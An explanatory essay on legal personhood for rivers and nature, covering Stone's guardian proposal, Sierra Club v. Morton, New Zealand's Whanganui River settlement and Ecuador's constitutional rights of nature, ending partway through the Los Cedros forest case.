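# Legal personhood for rivers and ecosystems, and whether it could serve other claimants that cannot act

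## What legal personhood is and how something that cannot act can have rights

A legal person is an entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Adults and children are legal persons, and so are companies, universities and states. Since 2006, some legal systems have added rivers, forests or nature as a whole. The legal rights they hold, known as rights of nature, belong to the ecosystem itself, not to the people who depend on it. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, for example, owns parts of its bed, and public officials owe it duties.

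Legal personhood for a river is less odd than it first looks, because some other owners also cannot hire a lawyer, sign a lease or notice that someone has wronged them.

A right in the strict sense corresponds to someone else's duty. If Ali has lent Maria money, Ali has a right to repayment because Maria has a duty to repay. In everyday speech, people also say that Jane has a "right" to look into her neighbour's garden, but she has only a permission, because the neighbour may block her view with a tall fence. A legal power is the ability to change legal positions on purpose, for example by signing a contract or waiving a debt. Standing is the right to bring a matter before a court. An entitlement, the broadest of these terms, is anything that a legal person owns or is owed, provided a court or authority will protect it.

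A company can own buildings and sue its debtors, although people must sign its documents for it. A newborn can inherit a house. In a trust, the trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary, who may be a baby or an adult who ignores the property entirely.

In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki analyzes the case of an infant who has property. Common-law countries such as England usually put a child's property in a trust. Many civil-law countries, such as those of continental Europe, let the child own it directly, with the right to enjoy it but not to administer it. Both arrangements involve three elements: the infant (Lauri), the guardian (Maria), and the collection of rights and duties under Lauri's name. Maria administers this collection for Lauri's benefit. If the property includes a house that is taxed yearly, many lawyers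 would say that Lauri owes the tax. Kurki thinks this is a confusion, since nobody expects a baby to pay anything. The duty is Maria's for as long as she is guardian, and it passes to whoever replaces her.

A guardian is a person or body with legal authority to act in the name of another, the ward, and a duty to act for it.

### A bundle with two halves

On the traditional view, whatever holds a legal right or duty is a person, and everything else is a thing. Some cases don't fit this division. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War could appeal against criminal convictions, which looks very much like a right, but they were still legally property. A medieval outlaw in England or Sweden lost his rights, but nobody could own him, so he was neither a person nor a thing.

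Kurki concludes that legal personhood is a bundle of separate "incidents", much as ownership is in legal theory. An entity can have most of them or only a few, and the border between persons and non-persons is fuzzy.

The passive incidents of legal personhood include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, and immunity from being owned. They also include the means of redress: standing in court, victim status in criminal law, and compensation for harm. A newborn has all of these. The active incidents are the competence to manage the passive ones without a representative, and responsibility for one's own crimes and the damage one causes. An adult of sound mind normally has both kinds.

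An infant can have standing without being able to sue, because standing only means that a suit can go ahead in the infant's name, and someone else can bring it. A holder can be owed something without acting, and needs a representative only for legal acts it cannot perform itself. So a non-agent claimant (an entity said to hold entitlements that it cannot itself claim, use, trade or defend) lacks only the active rights in the bundle, and a guardian can exercise most of those for it.

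Theorists disagree about whether such an entity really has rights. Under the will theory, a right is control over another's duty, like a creditor's choice to demand a debt or forgive it, so even an infant holds no rights, as Kurki notes in *Why Things Can Hold Rights*. Under the interest theory, a right exists where someone's duty serves the holder's interests. An infant can therefore hold rights, but a river can only if it has interests, which Kurki doubts.

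### Stone's polluted stream

The idea of giving this status to nature is usually traced to Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California. According to Morris's *Does Nature Have Rights?*, Stone first raised the idea in a first-year property class, mostly to keep the students awake. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone (1972) then seriously proposed legal rights for forests, oceans, rivers and "the natural environment as a whole".

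This did not mean that nobody could ever cut down a tree. Companies have rights too, Stone pointed out, and they still cannot plead the Fifth Amendment, the American protection against self-incrimination. What it did mean was fairly exact. As a minimum, some public body must be prepared to review actions that threaten the thing. Beyond that, Stone set three tests for a holder of rights:

- Someone can bring a legal action in the thing's own name.
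- The court must take injury to the thing itself into account when it decides whether to grant relief.
- The relief must benefit the thing.

Stone compares two slave-owning societies. In one, a master whose slave has been beaten can sue for the drop in the slave's market value. In the other, the slave can sue for pain and suffering and keep the money. Both societies discourage beatings to some degree, but only in the second does the slave hold a right.

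In 1972 an American stream, like a slave whose master sues, depended on someone else to go to court. If a factory polluted it, generally only a downstream landowner could sue, and that owner might not care, might be polluting too, or might depend on the factory for a living. If the pollution cost a hundred owners a total of $10,000 a year, each would lose about $100, and quite likely none would sue.

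If a landowner sues a factory for polluting a river, the judge weighs the owner's losses against what it would cost the factory to stop, but doesn't count the harm to fish and turtles. In 1886 Pennsylvania's highest court let a coal company go on discharging mine water, reasoning that "mere private personal inconveniences" had to yield to a great public industry.

Suppose a factory's pollution does $10,000 a year in damage to a stream, while the owners who sue lose $3,000. If stopping the pollution would cost the factory more than $3,000, it can pay the owners and continue. An injunction, a court order to stop, may not help, because the owners can agree not to enforce it in return for a payment. Any price between their $3,000 loss and the cost of the factory's next best option leaves both sides better off and the stream just as polluted.

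So when a downstream owner settles for cash, the stream fails all three tests. The owner brought the suit, only the owner's injury counted, and the owner received the money. The owner did nothing improper, because the rights sold in the settlement were the owner's own.

Stone's remedy was to make the stream a party to any such settlement, represented by a guardian, and to pay it damages. Where possible, the damages would equal the cost of restoring the stream by dredging it, restocking its fish, and washing out impurities. Stone did not expect this to end pollution. A factory whose product was valuable enough could still pay both the human victims and the stream, and continue polluting. The proposal gives the stream compensation and representation it did not have before, but it moves the risk of a sell-out from the landowner to the guardian, who can also settle on bad terms or for bad reasons.

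Much therefore depends on the guardian. Stone borrowed the model from the law on adults who can no longer manage their affairs. Under his proposal, a "friend" of a natural object who thinks it is in danger asks a court to appoint a guardian, which could well be an environmental group with its own lawyers and scientists. The guardian may inspect the land, monitor discharges, speak at hearings on water standards, and sue. Damages, and perhaps criminal fines, go into a trust fund that pays for repairs and the guardian's fees. Stone even suggested that the fund might pay out when a river floods somebody's crops. This fits Kurki's example of the infant's property tax, in which the ward holds the duty and other people carry it out.

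Why appoint anyone, though? A simpler rule would be open standing, which lets anyone sue on behalf of the rights-holder without an appointment. Stone's worry was repetition. A committee to save the trees loses its case, and two years later the same members come back under a new name. With one official guardian, a defeat binds the natural object, and the guardian also gets to know the ward over years instead of one lawsuit at a time. (The repetition problem does not vanish altogether. Stone saw that the guardian of a stream might lose, and the guardian of the whole river system might then sue the same factory. Courts would have to sort this out much as they do with class actions.)

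Stone answered the objection that no guardian could know what a natural object wants by arguing that it is easier to tell that a dry, yellowing lawn needs water than that "the United States" wants to appeal a judgment. His reply is fair for lawns, but less obviously so for a river on which farmers, eels and a power station all depend.

The weakest part of the scheme is the oversight of guardians. Stone conceded in a footnote that this problem is "particularly acute" where no human beneficiary has a selfish reason to keep watch. Shareholders watch directors because their own money is at stake, and an infant eventually grows up and can ask what the guardian did with the property. Stone suggested putting nature's guardians under the Attorney General, who already supervises charitable trusts in this way. But Stone also argued in the same article that attorneys general are too political and have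 too many other goals to protect nature reliably. Those problems would probably make them unreliable supervisors of guardians too.

### *Sierra Club v. Morton*

Stone's article influenced a Supreme Court justice unusually quickly. In 1969 the US Forest Service approved a plan by Walt Disney's company for a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a nearly untouched valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The resort would take 14,000 visitors a day, and the state proposed a 20-mile highway to bring them in. The Sierra Club, a conservation group with about 78,000 members, sued the federal officials responsible. It won a preliminary injunction, lost on appeal, and took the case to the Supreme Court.

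In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Club lost again, by four votes to three. The majority accepted that damage to scenery and ecology can count as an injury. But the law required "that the party seeking review be himself among the injured", and the Club had never said that its members used the valley.

The Club took a deliberate gamble by pleading harm to the valley alone, according to *The Trees Are Still Standing*, McKeown's history of the case drawn from court files and the Club's archives. To get an injunction, the Club had to show that its side would suffer more than Disney's. Its members' disappointment might look small next to a $35 million project, whereas the harm to the valley would not. In Stone's terms, the Club pleaded the right injury but was the wrong plaintiff to bring it. The majority left the Club free to ask the trial court for permission to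 amend its complaint. The rule was therefore less of a barrier than it sounds, since a group mostly needs to find a member who hikes in the area it wants to protect.

Justice William O. Douglas, a former director of the Sierra Club, dissented from the Supreme Court's decision. McKeown reports that he received Stone's article before publication, while the case was pending. According to EBSCO's summary, *Sierra Club v. Morton*, Douglas thought the case should have been named *Mineral King v. Morton*. He argued that a valley could have legal personality, since ships and corporations already did. In a passage of the dissent that people still quote, he wrote that a river as plaintiff represents a whole "ecological unit of life", from the insects and otters to the people who depend on the water.

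Douglas and Stone differed, however, on who should speak for a river. Stone wanted a court to appoint a guardian. Douglas would have let people with "a meaningful relation" to the water speak for it, such as a fisherman, a canoeist, a zoologist or a logger. The canoeist and the logger could make opposing claims on behalf of the same river.

A dissent binds no court, and the idea first became law a long way from the Supreme Court.

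### From Tamaqua to some 35 countries

In the early 2000s Tamaqua, a small borough in the coal country of eastern Pennsylvania, faced a plan to dump fly ash, river dredgings and sewage sludge into an old mining pit on its edge. On 19 September 2006 its council passed an ordinance under which "natural communities, and ecosystems" count as persons for enforcing their civil rights. The Pagosa Daily Post's *20th Anniversary of 'Rights of Nature'* (2026) calls this the first such law in the Western legal system, though it mentions evidence of a tribal law from 2002. The essay comes from the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, the campaign group that gave the borough legal help.

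Ecuador wrote rights of nature into its constitution in 2008. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and an Indian court did the same for the Ganges and Yamuna that year. Indian courts had long treated Hindu deities as legal persons. As of September 2026, the campaign group counts more than 35 countries that recognise rights of nature "in some way", along with over 60 local governments and tribal nations in the United States.

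That count comes from an advocate, and "in some way" covers quite different legal arrangements. Kurki, following the political scientists Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin, separates two models. Ecuador and Bolivia give nature a special list of rights, such as respect for its existence and the regeneration of its cycles. New Zealand gives one river the ordinary attributes of a legal person, including the ability to own property. The law can also protect a mountain indirectly, by leaving its legal status unchanged and creating a "Mountain X Management Entity" to protect it. Kurki thinks this might work much the same in practice, though the symbolism differs.

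Whichever form lawmakers choose, they have to decide who appoints the people who act for the ward and what the ward holds, such as land, money, or a general right to exist. They also have to decide whether only one guardian may sue or anyone can. Because the ward can't pay for lawyers and scientists or check the guardian itself, others have to do both.

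## The Whanganui River: an owner that acts through an appointed office

The Whanganui River flows 290 kilometres from the mountains of New Zealand's central North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Māori who live along it, the Whanganui Iwi, regard it as an ancestor. (An iwi is a tribe, and the smaller kin groups within it are hapū.) The river's legal personhood came out of a property dispute that lasted more than a century.

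From the mid-1880s the Crown (the New Zealand state) cleared the river for steamboats and removed the weirs where Māori caught eels and lampreys. Some people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted of crimes. A 1903 law then declared that the beds of all navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. The iwi petitioned Parliament, and from 1938 to 1962 they fought over the riverbed in one of the longest cases in the country's history. They lost, despite several findings that they had held the bed in 1840, when Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The case also wasn't quite the one they had wanted to bring, because English law let them claim title to a riverbed, whereas they thought of the river as one thing that nobody could split into bed, banks and water. In the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017),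 the Crown acknowledges most of this history and apologises for its part in it.

The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty, reported on the river in 1999. As Ireland (2021), in *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa*, a master's dissertation in planning, recounts, the Tribunal's majority wanted to give the iwi a veto. Nobody would get a resource consent relating to the river unless the iwi's trust board approved. (A resource consent is the permit that New Zealand councils issue for such things as taking water, discharging waste or building in a riverbed.)

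The iwi and the Crown had both claimed the riverbed. On 5 August 2014 they signed a settlement deed, the New Zealand Government's *Ruruku Whakatupua* (2014), which Parliament put into law in March 2017. Under the settlement, the river itself owns what had been the Crown's parts of the riverbed.

### Two people who speak for the river

Section 12 of the Act recognises Te Awa Tupua as a single living whole that runs from the mountains to the sea, including "all its physical and metaphysical elements". In section 14, the New Zealand Parliament gave it "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". Only Te Pou Tupua, an office that two people hold together, can exercise them, much as the guardian does for Kurki's infant with property. Unlike the river, the infant will eventually take over from its guardian. This arrangement rules out open standing, because only Te Pou Tupua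 can go to court in the river's name, though other people can still go to court over the river in their own names.

Te Pou Tupua has to act in the river's interests and in keeping with four values, which section 13 sets out under the name Tupua te Kawa:

- The river is a source of spiritual and physical sustenance.
- It flows from the mountains to the sea as one whole.
- "I am the River and the River is me": the iwi and hapū have a connection with the river that they cannot give away, and a responsibility for its health.
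- Small and large streams join to form one river, and its many communities should likewise work together for its health.

None of these sets a minimum flow or a limit on mud. They resemble the statement of purpose in a charity's founding document, which fixes what the money is for and leaves the rest to the trustees.

The iwi with interests in the river (the Act lists eight, including Whanganui Iwi) nominate one member of Te Pou Tupua, and the Minister for the Environment nominates the other on the Crown's behalf. Each side must give the other its candidate's name and invite comments. They then appoint both members jointly for three years. A member can be removed only if both nominators agree, so neither side can dismiss its own nominee alone. Under the deed, the New Zealand Government and the iwi expect the two members to decide by agreement, and neither member has a casting vote.

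The first two members, appointed in 2017, were Dame Tariana Turia, a former government minister, and Turama Hawira. In 2022 Parliament added a rule that members whose terms have run out stay in office until somebody reappoints or replaces them. Without this rule, a delay in nominating members could have left the river with no one to act for it.

Under section 19, the office, Te Pou Tupua, speaks for the river, protects its health and well-being, looks after its land, and runs its fund. It may take part in any official process that affects the river if other legislation would entitle it to. It must also find ways to consult the iwi and hapū and report to them. Each year it publishes a report with accounts, which a minister presents to Parliament, and the Auditor-General audits the office. Either nominator can then ask for more information.

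### Advisers and river users

Two further bodies surround the office, and they have quite different loyalties.

Te Karewao is a group of advisers. Ngā Tāngata Tiaki o Whanganui, the trust that represents Whanganui Iwi, appoints one member, the other iwi appoint one, and the local councils appoint one. When a matter concerns a single stretch of river, the iwi and hapū of that stretch appoint a fourth. The advisers must act in the river's interests, as Te Pou Tupua must, but they can't make decisions on its behalf.

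Te Kōpuka, with up to 17 members, brings together people who use or manage the river. In section 32 the New Zealand Parliament divided the seats as follows:

| Who appoints the member, or whose interests the member represents | Seats |
|---|---|
| The Whanganui Iwi trust | 1 |
| Iwi with interests in the river | up to 5 |
| Local councils | up to 4 |
| Department of Conservation | 1 |
| Fish and Game Council | 1 |
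| Genesis Energy | 1 |
| Environmental groups, tourism, recreation, and farming and other primary industries | 1 each |

Te Kōpuka's main job is to write a strategy, Te Heke Ngahuru, on the river's problems and what people should do about them. Because it doesn't act for the river, it is less odd that its members include Genesis Energy, a majority state-owned electricity company that diverts some of the river's headwaters. The members aim for consensus, and if that fails they can decide by 75 percent of those voting. With all 17 voting, that takes 13 votes, so any five members can block a decision. The iwi have up to six seats and can therefore block one without other members' support, which Genesis can't do.

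The members of Te Kōpuka also owe the river a weaker duty. Te Kōpuka must have "particular regard" to the river's status and values, whereas Te Pou Tupua must act in the river's interests. This division seems reasonable, since it lets people with competing interests bargain with each other while the guardian stays out of the bargaining.

The bargaining has been slow. Te Kōpuka had to publish a draft strategy within 18 months of the settlement taking effect, or by about November 2018. Three years after that deadline, Ireland found the draft was still unfinished.

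### What the river owns and what it doesn't

Under section 41, Te Awa Tupua fully owns the parts of the riverbed that used to belong to the Crown, along with the Crown's gravel, sand and shingle in them. Roads, railways, existing structures and the part of the bed in the marine and coastal area are excluded. "Bed" covers the ground below the river, the plants attached to it, the air above and the space the water fills, but not the water.

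Nobody can sell, give away or mortgage this land while it remains riverbed (section 43). Te Pou Tupua can lease parts of it for less than 35 years and sell the gravel. If the Whanganui shifts its course over other Crown land of the same kinds, the river generally comes to own the new bed, and the dry old bed can go back to the Crown.

The guardian, Te Pou Tupua, doesn't control everything the river owns. Where the bed lies in a national park, conservation area or reserve, the New Zealand Parliament restored that status immediately after the transfer, and the conservation authorities still manage it.

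The river also holds a fund, Te Korotete, which Te Pou Tupua runs. The New Zealand Government agreed in the deed to pay NZ$30 million to set it up. Under section 59, Te Pou Tupua must distribute the Crown's contribution through open competition. Anyone except a government department may apply for a grant, but not a loan, and the projects should not replace work that already has funding.

Te Pou Tupua can't simply spend the $30 million on a lawsuit, but it can use the fund's income and any later donations for its own work. At a 4 percent return, the full $30 million would earn $1.2 million a year. The Crown also contributes $200,000 a year for 20 years towards members' fees, advisers and office support. Unlike the stream in Stone's proposal, the river has money without first having to win in court.

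The list of what the river doesn't own is longer. Sections 16 and 46 leave rights in water unchanged and give the river no property in fish or other wildlife. Private owners keep their parts of the riverbed unless they agree to transfer them. For Māori freehold land, the owners of at least 75 percent of the land must consent. The public keeps its access and its right to navigate. Existing resource consents continue, as do the existing rights of companies that the state wholly or partly owns, including Genesis.

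The river owns land in its bed but not the water, even though section 7 of the Act defines the river to include its water, tributaries, lakes and wetlands. This is consistent, as people don't own their blood in the way they own a house, but it means that ownership protects the bed much better than the flow.

### Who pays if the river owes money

As a legal person with "liabilities", the river can in principle lose a lawsuit. It could owe money as a landowner, for instance, though the Act makes no special provision for flooded crops, the case Stone had in mind.

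Under section 21, the two members of Te Pou Tupua are not personally liable for what they do in that role if they act in good faith. The office is responsible for the river's debts. Section 56 and a schedule to it exempt the river from the most likely sources of debt, which are contamination from the years when the Crown held the land, structures and authorised activities that were there before the transfer, and public access and navigation. The Crown keeps any liability it already had for these.

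If Te Pou Tupua faces a bill it can't pay, it must notify the iwi's trust and two ministers. They must consider any proposals for paying it, but they don't have to help. The river could therefore become insolvent, though its creditors presumably couldn't seize the bed, given the ban on transferring it.

The riverbed is exempt from local property taxes, so Kurki's puzzle about the baby who owes property tax doesn't come up. For income tax, the river and Te Pou Tupua count as one person, whose income is exempt unless the office spends money outside its purposes.

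### Two strengths of duty

Most threats to a river come from lawful activities that officials have approved, so the protection its new status gives depends largely on what it requires of those officials. Section 15 uses two phrases that sound almost alike.

Under some two dozen laws, including those on conservation, fisheries and national parks, officials must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and its four values. Regional and district councils must do the same when they write or change a plan under the Resource Management Act 1991, New Zealand's main environmental law. The plan itself has to provide for the river, so one that acknowledged the river's indivisibility but ignored its tributaries would probably fail.

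For other decisions under the Resource Management Act, including resource consents, officials need only "have particular regard to" the status and values. They must take these seriously but may conclude that something else matters more. Ireland, following the legal scholar Linda Te Aho, calls this wording rather weak. The duty is therefore stronger for general rules than for individual permits, which determine whether someone can, for example, put a pipe in the river.

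Both duties have limits. Officials must carry them out consistently with the purpose of whichever law they are applying, which for the Resource Management Act is "sustainable management", and they keep their discretion. But section 15 allows them to treat the river's status as the deciding factor, and any written decision must explain how they complied with the duties. This explanation may be useful because it gives anyone challenging the decision specific reasoning to dispute.

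The New Zealand Parliament keeps changing which laws the duties apply to. It amended the list of laws that carry the stronger duty four times between February 2024 and July 2026. The Fast-track Approvals Act 2024, which created a quicker route to approval for large projects, made one of these amendments by adding an entry. In December 2025 the government introduced bills to replace the Resource Management Act. The river's legal status has much of its effect through that Act, so a great deal depends on how the replacement carries these duties over.

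### Suppose a power company wants more water

The Tongariro Power Scheme, which Genesis runs, diverts headwaters of the Whanganui through its power stations. The Crown knew that Whanganui Iwi had concerns about the scheme but failed to consult them. In the 2017 Act, the Crown acknowledges that this failure breached the Treaty, that the iwi see the diversion as conflicting with their customary law, and that the diversion "remains a significant grievance". It also acknowledges how much the river contributes to New Zealand's electricity. The settlement left the diversion in place because existing consents continue.

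Suppose a power company applies to divert more headwater and needs a new intake to do it. The company must get a resource consent for the water from the regional council. If the council will notify others of the application, or is likely to, it must inform Te Pou Tupua.

The council next decides whether Te Pou Tupua is an "affected person", which under the Resource Management Act generally means someone who would suffer at least minor harmful effects. Under section 46, the council "may" recognise it as one but does not have to, even when the plan is to take water out of the river. If the council does, Te Pou Tupua can make its case against the diversion and could generally appeal afterwards. In November 2021 Ireland could find no sign that any council had recognised it as an affected person, though one might have done so without making it public.

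Suppose that Te Pou Tupua instead supports the project, perhaps because the company has offered to restore a wetland. Normally, when an affected person approves an application in writing, the council must disregard the effects on that person. The New Zealand Parliament exempted the river from this rule in section 63, so the council must still consider every effect on the Whanganui even if Te Pou Tupua consents. This addresses part of the danger of a sell-out in Stone's scheme, because a poor bargain by the guardian doesn't stop the council from considering the harm.

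The council must consult Te Pou Tupua when it picks the people who will hear the application. It must also have particular regard to a register of hearing commissioners that includes people with knowledge of the river and of Māori custom. It doesn't have to choose from the register.

The council or its panel decides. They must have particular regard to the river's status, its four values and, once it exists, Te Kōpuka's strategy. They can refuse the diversion, allow it with conditions, or allow it over Te Pou Tupua's objection. Under section 46, using water, which includes taking, damming and diverting it, does not require Te Pou Tupua's consent.

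The intake is another matter, because it has to stand on something. Building on the bed is not a use of water under the Act, and a landowner can normally refuse to have a structure on its land. Whose permission the company needs therefore depends on the spot it picks:

| Where the intake would stand | Who decides as landowner |
|---|---|
| Former Crown bed with no conservation status | Te Pou Tupua |
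| Bed in a national park, conservation area or reserve | The conservation authorities, although the river owns the land |
| Bed that the Crown holds for electricity generation | The Crown |
| Privately owned bed | The private owner |

The guardian has something close to a veto only in the top row. Even there, the state could use its public works powers to acquire a lesser right over the land, such as an easement, though it would have to involve Te Pou Tupua in working out the terms. A company that could take more water through its existing intake might not need the river's permission at all.

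Power over the riverbed is still useful, because a firm that needs a lease will talk to Te Pou Tupua early and may offer changes to the project to get one. But the Act protects the river from the diversion itself only as far as the council is persuaded to protect it.

### What changed in practice

Ireland went to Whanganui in 2021 to find out whether any of this affected how people made decisions. She interviewed seven people: two tour operators, a farm consultant, a Department of Conservation employee, a public planner, and two private planning consultants interviewed together. She also analyzed one consent application. She looked for changes in procedure (what the law made people do) and in substance (such as how they designed a project or thought about the river).

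Ireland found that the Act had required few changes, but that people had made more of them voluntarily. Several people said that nobody had yet required them to do anything differently. But the private consultants had begun to approach hapū before designing a project, instead of showing them a finished design. When the Department of Conservation had to put a peg in the river to mark the limit of a fishing area, its staff spoke to the iwi's trust first, whereas previously they would just have checked with the council. The public planner had started to ask where a building site's stormwater went, even if the site was 900 metres from the river.

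Some practices had not changed. One tour operator complained that when a river business is sold, its operating permit often passes to the buyer like any other asset, without the buyer having to talk to the local people, which a new applicant would have to do.

The consent application concerned a washout-damaged culvert under a state highway. The applicant, a Crown body, invited hapū representatives to the site, where they discussed the design, ecology and monitoring. The hapū mostly wanted the new culvert in quickly, before more sediment reached the river. The consultants had assessed the project against the four values, and the iwi's trust objected that only the hapū could make such an assessment.

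Despite the friendly meetings, the hapū gave no written approval. The consultants attributed this to a preference for speaking over writing. Ireland suggests another possible reason: written approval would have let the council disregard the effects on the hapū. This seems quite plausible to me as an account of the incentives, because section 63 protects only Te Pou Tupua from that consequence.

This evidence is thin. Seven people described their own behaviour, and some of them had been planting trees and monitoring eels for years before the Act. The larger public planning body in the area, which should have had the most experience of applying the law, declined to take part. Ireland also didn't formally interview the iwi's trust or any hapū. Her study makes it likely that the Act got some people talking earlier, but she didn't measure the condition of the river, so the study can't show whether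 the water is any cleaner.

### Is it a weak right of nature, or something else?

The obvious criticism is that the river became a legal person but got very little to defend itself with. Ireland cites the water law scholars Erin O'Donnell and Elizabeth Macpherson, who argue that preserving all the existing consents and property rights weakens the river's own rights. She also shares a worry, raised before the Act, that the river's status would give way whenever it conflicted with development under the Resource Management Act. The Tribunal's majority had proposed that the iwi approve each consent, but even diverting the river doesn't require Te Pou Tupua's approval.

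One reply is that this criticism judges the Act by the wrong standard. The consultants in Ireland's study had once thought of the river's personhood as rights-of-nature activism. The chair of the iwi's trust then explained to them that the negotiators had spent decades looking for a way to describe the people's relationship with the river, and had chosen legal personhood because it was the nearest concept that non-Māori would understand. On this view, the Act is a way to bring Māori law into state law, and "person" is a translation of that relationship.

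The Act strongly supports this reading. Parliament recorded in section 71 that the recognition of Te Awa Tupua is based on the customary law and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi. One of the river's four values concerns people's responsibility to it. The iwi's trust has its own right, separate from Te Pou Tupua's role, to make submissions and be heard on matters affecting the river, wherever a process for that exists. Members of the iwi can also carry out customary activities on the river without the usual permits, including rebuilding the kinds of eel and lamprey weirs that the Crown once tore out, although the fishing still needs authorisation.

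New Zealand's other two cases also came from settlements of Māori claims against the Crown. Te Urewera, a forest and former national park, became a legal person in 2014, and Taranaki Maunga, a volcano, did in 2025. Some critics of the worldwide rights-of-nature movement make an exception for New Zealand because they see its arrangements as negotiated compromises about particular places.

I think the reply is a good answer to anyone who expected the Act to work like a bill of rights for rivers, but a much weaker answer to the complaint about water. Whanganui Iwi wanted the river whole, and the diversion of its headwaters is their grievance as much as any environmentalist's. Parliament described the settlement as a "significant compromise" on their part.

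The Waikato River is a useful comparison because it isn't a legal person. Under a 2010 settlement, five iwi share in decisions about the river through the Waikato River Authority. The settlement also produced the Vision and Strategy, a document that sets a baseline for the river's health using both Māori knowledge and scientific data. Ireland notes that this document forms part of the regional policy statement, which regional plans must give effect to.

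That binds officials much more tightly than Te Kōpuka's strategy will. A council on the Whanganui must have particular regard to the strategy and reconsider its plans in light of it, but can then leave them unchanged. A council on the Waikato must write plans that carry out that river's strategy. Someone who cared only about water quality might well choose the Waikato arrangement, even though it doesn't make the river a legal person.

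The Waikato arrangement doesn't give the river land of its own, though, or an office that can refuse a lease in its name. The two approaches are also compatible, since section 37 of the Te Awa Tupua Act already allows the regional council to adopt Te Kōpuka's strategy, in whole or in part, into its own policy statement. Adopting it would give the Whanganui much of what the Waikato has.

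## Ecuador: rights of nature that anyone may enforce

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature throughout the country and lets anyone go to court to defend them, including people who live far from the damage and have lost nothing by it. This is open standing, which Stone rejected in favour of an appointed guardian. Ecuador has no office to defend nature's rights, unlike New Zealand, where Parliament created one to act for a single river.

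### What nature is entitled to

Under Article 10, nature holds the rights that the constitution recognises for it, which four later articles set out. These articles also call nature Pachamama, an Andean name often translated as Mother Earth.

- Article 71 gives nature a right to respect for its existence and to the upkeep and renewal of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Any "person, community, people or nationality" may demand that public authorities enforce this. (A nationality here is an Indigenous nation.)
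- Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, on top of any compensation owed to people who depend on the damaged ecosystem.
- Article 73 obliges the state to take precautionary and restrictive measures against activities that may wipe out species, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles.
- Article 74 gives people a right to benefit from the environment and its resources so that they can live well.

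Article 72 addresses the problem in Stone's article of the landowner who settles with the polluter for cash. If an oil company pays the fishermen whose catch it has ruined, it still owes the river a clean-up. But Article 74 lets people continue farming, fishing and logging, and judges have to decide how much of this the other three articles allow.

Unlike the Whanganui River, nature in Ecuador has no guardian, property or fund, and the state owns a good deal of it. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021) cites Article 408, which makes biodiversity the inalienable property of the state. Kurki counts immunity from being owned among the ordinary incidents of legal personhood. Nature in Ecuador is therefore an unusual legal person, because it lacks that immunity but can still win a lawsuit against the state that owns it.

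### From a complaint to a binding precedent

People usually enforce these rights through a protective action, a quick constitutional lawsuit aimed mainly at public authorities. It goes through up to four stages:

1. Someone files a claim with a local judge. They don't need a lawyer to file it or an injury of their own. They can also ask for precautionary measures, which are temporary orders to prevent or halt the harm.
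2. The judge holds a hearing and rules.
3. The losing side can appeal to the provincial court.
4. The final judgment goes to the Constitutional Court, which selects some cases for review. A chamber of three judges, chosen at random, considers a draft ruling and passes it to the full court of nine. What the full court decides binds other judges.

Nobody has a right to the last stage. The Constitutional Court picks cases in which it wants to set a precedent, so a good claim that fails on appeal may simply end there. (A party can separately complain that a judgment violated its own constitutional rights, but this is a different and narrower procedure.)

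The rules on proof favour the claimant. Under Article 86, the judge presumes that the claimant's allegations are true if a public body fails to disprove them or to supply information. Article 397 requires whoever runs an activity to show that it poses no environmental danger. These rules may matter almost as much as the right itself to a claimant who cannot afford scientists. Officials and judges must also read unclear environmental laws in the way that most favours nature.

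A judge who finds a violation must order full reparation, which means, where possible, restoring things to how they were. The judge can cancel a permit, order compensation or a public apology, refer officials for punishment, and require changes to prevent the violation from happening again. Because nature can't hold money, orders to do or stop something matter more than damages.

### The Los Cedros forest

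Los Cedros is 6,400 hectares of steep, roadless cloud forest in north-western Ecuador. In 1994 the government declared it a "protected forest", a weaker category than national park. Article 407 bans metal mining in the national park next door, but the ban doesn't mention protected forests.

On 3 March 2017 the mining ministry granted two concessions in the area, totalling 9,909 hectares, to the state mining company ENAMI, whose partner was the Canadian firm Cornerstone. The concessions covered 68 percent of the forest, according to Mongabay's *Mining company pressing to enter Ecuador's Los Cedros Protected Forest* (2020), and the companies began operations that July. The first phase of exploration had no environmental registration, the permit for activities that the environment ministry considers low-impact, until the ministry issued one in December.

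The Constitutional Court of Ecuador later reviewed how the ministry had issued this permit. Someone had entered data into a computer system, which produced the registration automatically. The judges found no sign that officials had considered the forest's species. The company's environmental management plan mostly copied legal rules.

On 5 November 2018 the mayor and the legal representative of Cotacachi, the local municipality, sued the environment minister and ENAMI's general manager on behalf of nature. They also argued that officials had failed to consult local communities. Although any person may enforce the rights of nature, the first to do so in court for this forest was an elected politician rather than a private citizen.

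A local judge rejected the claim eight days later as an administrative matter. In June 2019 the provincial court cancelled the registration, but only because officials had not consulted the communities. The municipality had stopped the project, but neither court had examined the forest's rights. It took a complaint to the Constitutional Court, which found it inadmissible. The Court considered the forest's rights only because it selected the case for review in May 2020.

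At the hearing that October, the judges heard from orchid and bat specialists, several mining companies, the Chamber of Mines, and village leaders. Grijalva (2025), in *Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment*, recalls that some residents asked the Court to keep the concessions because mining brought jobs and the companies helped maintain the roads. Agustín Grijalva drafted the ruling as a judge, so he knows the case well but is hardly neutral about it.

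### What lives there, and what a mine would do

The ruling describes the forest's species at length. Researchers had compared Los Cedros with three other remnants of cloud forest and found 157 species only in Los Cedros, 106 of them orchids. In three nights they collected 40 species of caddisfly, a stream insect, and about 15 of these were probably new to science. By 2000 western Ecuador had lost some 96 percent of its old-growth forest.

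The figure that people quote most is 178 species at high risk of extinction. The Court's table divides them as follows:

| Category | Species |
|---|---|
| Critically endangered | 2 |
| Endangered | 24 |
| Vulnerable | 99 |
| Near threatened | 53 |

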